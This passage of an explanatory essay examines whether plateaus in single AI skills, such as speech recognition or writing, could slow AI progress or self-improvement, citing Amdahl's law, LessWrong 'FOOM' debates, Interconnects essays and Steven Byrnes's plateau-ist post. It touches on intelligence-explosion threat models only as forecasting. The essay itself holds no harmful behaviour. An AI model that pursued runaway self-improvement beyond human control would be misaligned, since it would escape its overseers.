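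Scaruffi (2018) still used the argument years later in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, citing speech recognition as one of the practical problems that popular books about superhuman AI overlook. By then, Microsoft and IBM had reduced the error rate on Switchboard to about 5%.

The blogger was right that faster computers were not enough without a better model. But a plateau in one skill is weak evidence about other skills, especially when nobody was running the test that could have shown improvement. Computing power can also seem useless until someone finds a method that can use it. In the 1990s, some of the strongest programs for the board game Go relied so heavily on handwritten knowledge that a faster processor did not make them play better. Later programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a move's value by playing out many possible games, and more computing power made them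 stronger.

### Whether one stuck skill could stop self-improvement

The speech plateau also bears on the idea of an "intelligence explosion". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to improve its own design could set off such an explosion, in which each version builds a better one. People on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, call this kind of sudden takeoff "FOOM". *State of play of AI progress*, an April 2025 essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, discusses what might slow it down.

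*What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, a LessWrong post from 2010, considers three reasons AI might not undergo runaway self-improvement. Humanity might destroy itself first, computer hardware might reach a physical limit, or there might be no better software left to find. The post notes that a machine at either of these limits could still be far more powerful than people. The limits apply to AI as a whole, so a plateau in one skill would matter only if self-improvement depended on that skill.

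One reader suggested in the comments that the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, might be such an obstacle. Designing computer chips involves a version of this problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. If no such method exists, the difficulty of designing better chips might grow faster than the chips improve.

Another reader replied that a machine would not have to solve every case, because it could use patterns in the cases that come up in real designs, as people do. The first reader agreed, and later decided that this greatly weakened the original objection. Similarly, machines became accurate at recognizing speech on telephone calls without solving every problem a listener could face.

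Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows when a bottleneck matters most. If a share s of the work cannot go any faster, and everything else becomes f times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ f)

Suppose AI makes 90% of AI research a hundred times as fast but leaves the other 10% unchanged. Research overall becomes only about nine times as fast. Even if the 90% took no time, the overall speed-up would be tenfold. If only 1% is unchanged, a hundredfold speed-up of the rest makes research about 50 times as fast.

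*Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 Interconnects essay, applies this idea to AI laboratories. A researcher gains a lot from three or four AI agents working on different parts of a problem, but few people could find useful work for 300 or 400. Agents also tend to suggest similar solutions, and managers still have to decide which experiments get expensive computing time. The essay therefore predicts that AI will speed up its own development, but that progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

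The formula doesn't account for changes in how people work. A laboratory might find a way to avoid the slow step, or have people do it while machines do everything else. How much a plateau slows AI research also depends on which skill is stuck. A plateau in choosing worthwhile experiments could slow it a great deal, but even a permanent plateau in speech recognition would hardly slow it, because a machine can read papers and write programs without recognizing speech.

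A long plateau in one skill also does not guarantee slow progress afterwards, because gaining the missing skill may cause a jump in overall ability. Chimpanzees have excellent vision, movement and social skills, but human ancestors added language and came to dominate the planet with a brain only about three times as large. If an AI system were strong at almost everything needed for research except one skill, improving that skill might similarly make the whole system much more useful. Under Amdahl's law, too, removing the last slow step can speed up a process more than all the previous improvements.

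### Whether general progress carries a stuck skill along

The argument against a lasting bottleneck is that a skill can improve because AI in general does. On word sense tasks, for example, general language models took until 2025 to match a specialised system from 2021, but by September 2026 the best ones, which were trained for a wide range of uses, were far ahead of it. Training on ordinary text also improved results on parsing and the Winograd schemas, although researchers then trained those systems further for each task.

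Speech recognition has benefited less consistently. In Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, adding a large language model hardly helped a recogniser that had already been trained on plenty of speech. More text also provides little training in separating two people who speak at once. General progress is most likely to improve a skill if the training data contains what the system lacks for that skill.

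In the 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defines an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who expects large language models to stop improving before they can radically change the world. Byrnes holds this view but does not defend it there. He argues that the view gives little reassurance about AI in the long run, because researchers could invent a different kind of system within 10 or 20 years. Speech recognition went through such a change when neural networks replaced Gaussian mixtures.

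In June 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess programs keep getting better but will never take over the world. A chess program would reach a "plateau" of 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that matter.

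The example shows how a combined score can mislead. If the program improves from 80% to 100% on the chess puzzles and always gets the trivia wrong, its total rises from 40% to 50% and then stops. The total alone doesn't show that the program solves every puzzle but can't answer any of the trivia. Word error rate has a similar weakness, because it can fall as a recogniser improves on common words, even if the recogniser does no better on surnames.

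Byrnes's revised claim is harder to test than the original. A flat score on one skill would not show that language models will always be bad at it, as the history of the Winograd schemas shows. Developers also keep changing how they build and train the models, so if a future system gains one of the missing skills, people may disagree about whether it is still a language model.

### How unevenly current models improve

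Interconnects calls current models "jagged", meaning very good at some things and surprisingly poor at others. According to the essay, they have made large gains in programming, while the quality of their writing has mostly levelled off. It attributes this difference to disagreement about what good writing is. Tests can show whether a program works, but readers may disagree about whether the same paragraph is vivid or overwritten.

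If this explanation is right, the plateau in writing resembles the disagreement over WordNet's finest distinctions, where the answer key is part of the problem. But the essay gives no measurements of writing quality, so its claim rests on the judgement of people who use and build the models. A useful test would have readers rate writing by old and new models, then analyse each reader's ratings separately. If each reader's ratings improved steadily, that would mean combining incompatible tastes had hidden the progress.

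Measured performance can be uneven within a single skill. A leading model matches experts at choosing between broad word senses but falls behind them on finer distinctions. Speech recognition systems that make few errors on clear speech still do badly in meetings.

These results compare performance at one time, so they do not show that the weaker abilities have stopped improving. The word sense scores from 2025 and 2026 show how quickly a gap can close. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored almost nine points below a human expert on the sample of 400 questions, and a forecast based only on the specialised systems of the previous few years would have predicted little change. The following year, the best score on the corrected test was higher than that expert's, though the questions and labels differed.
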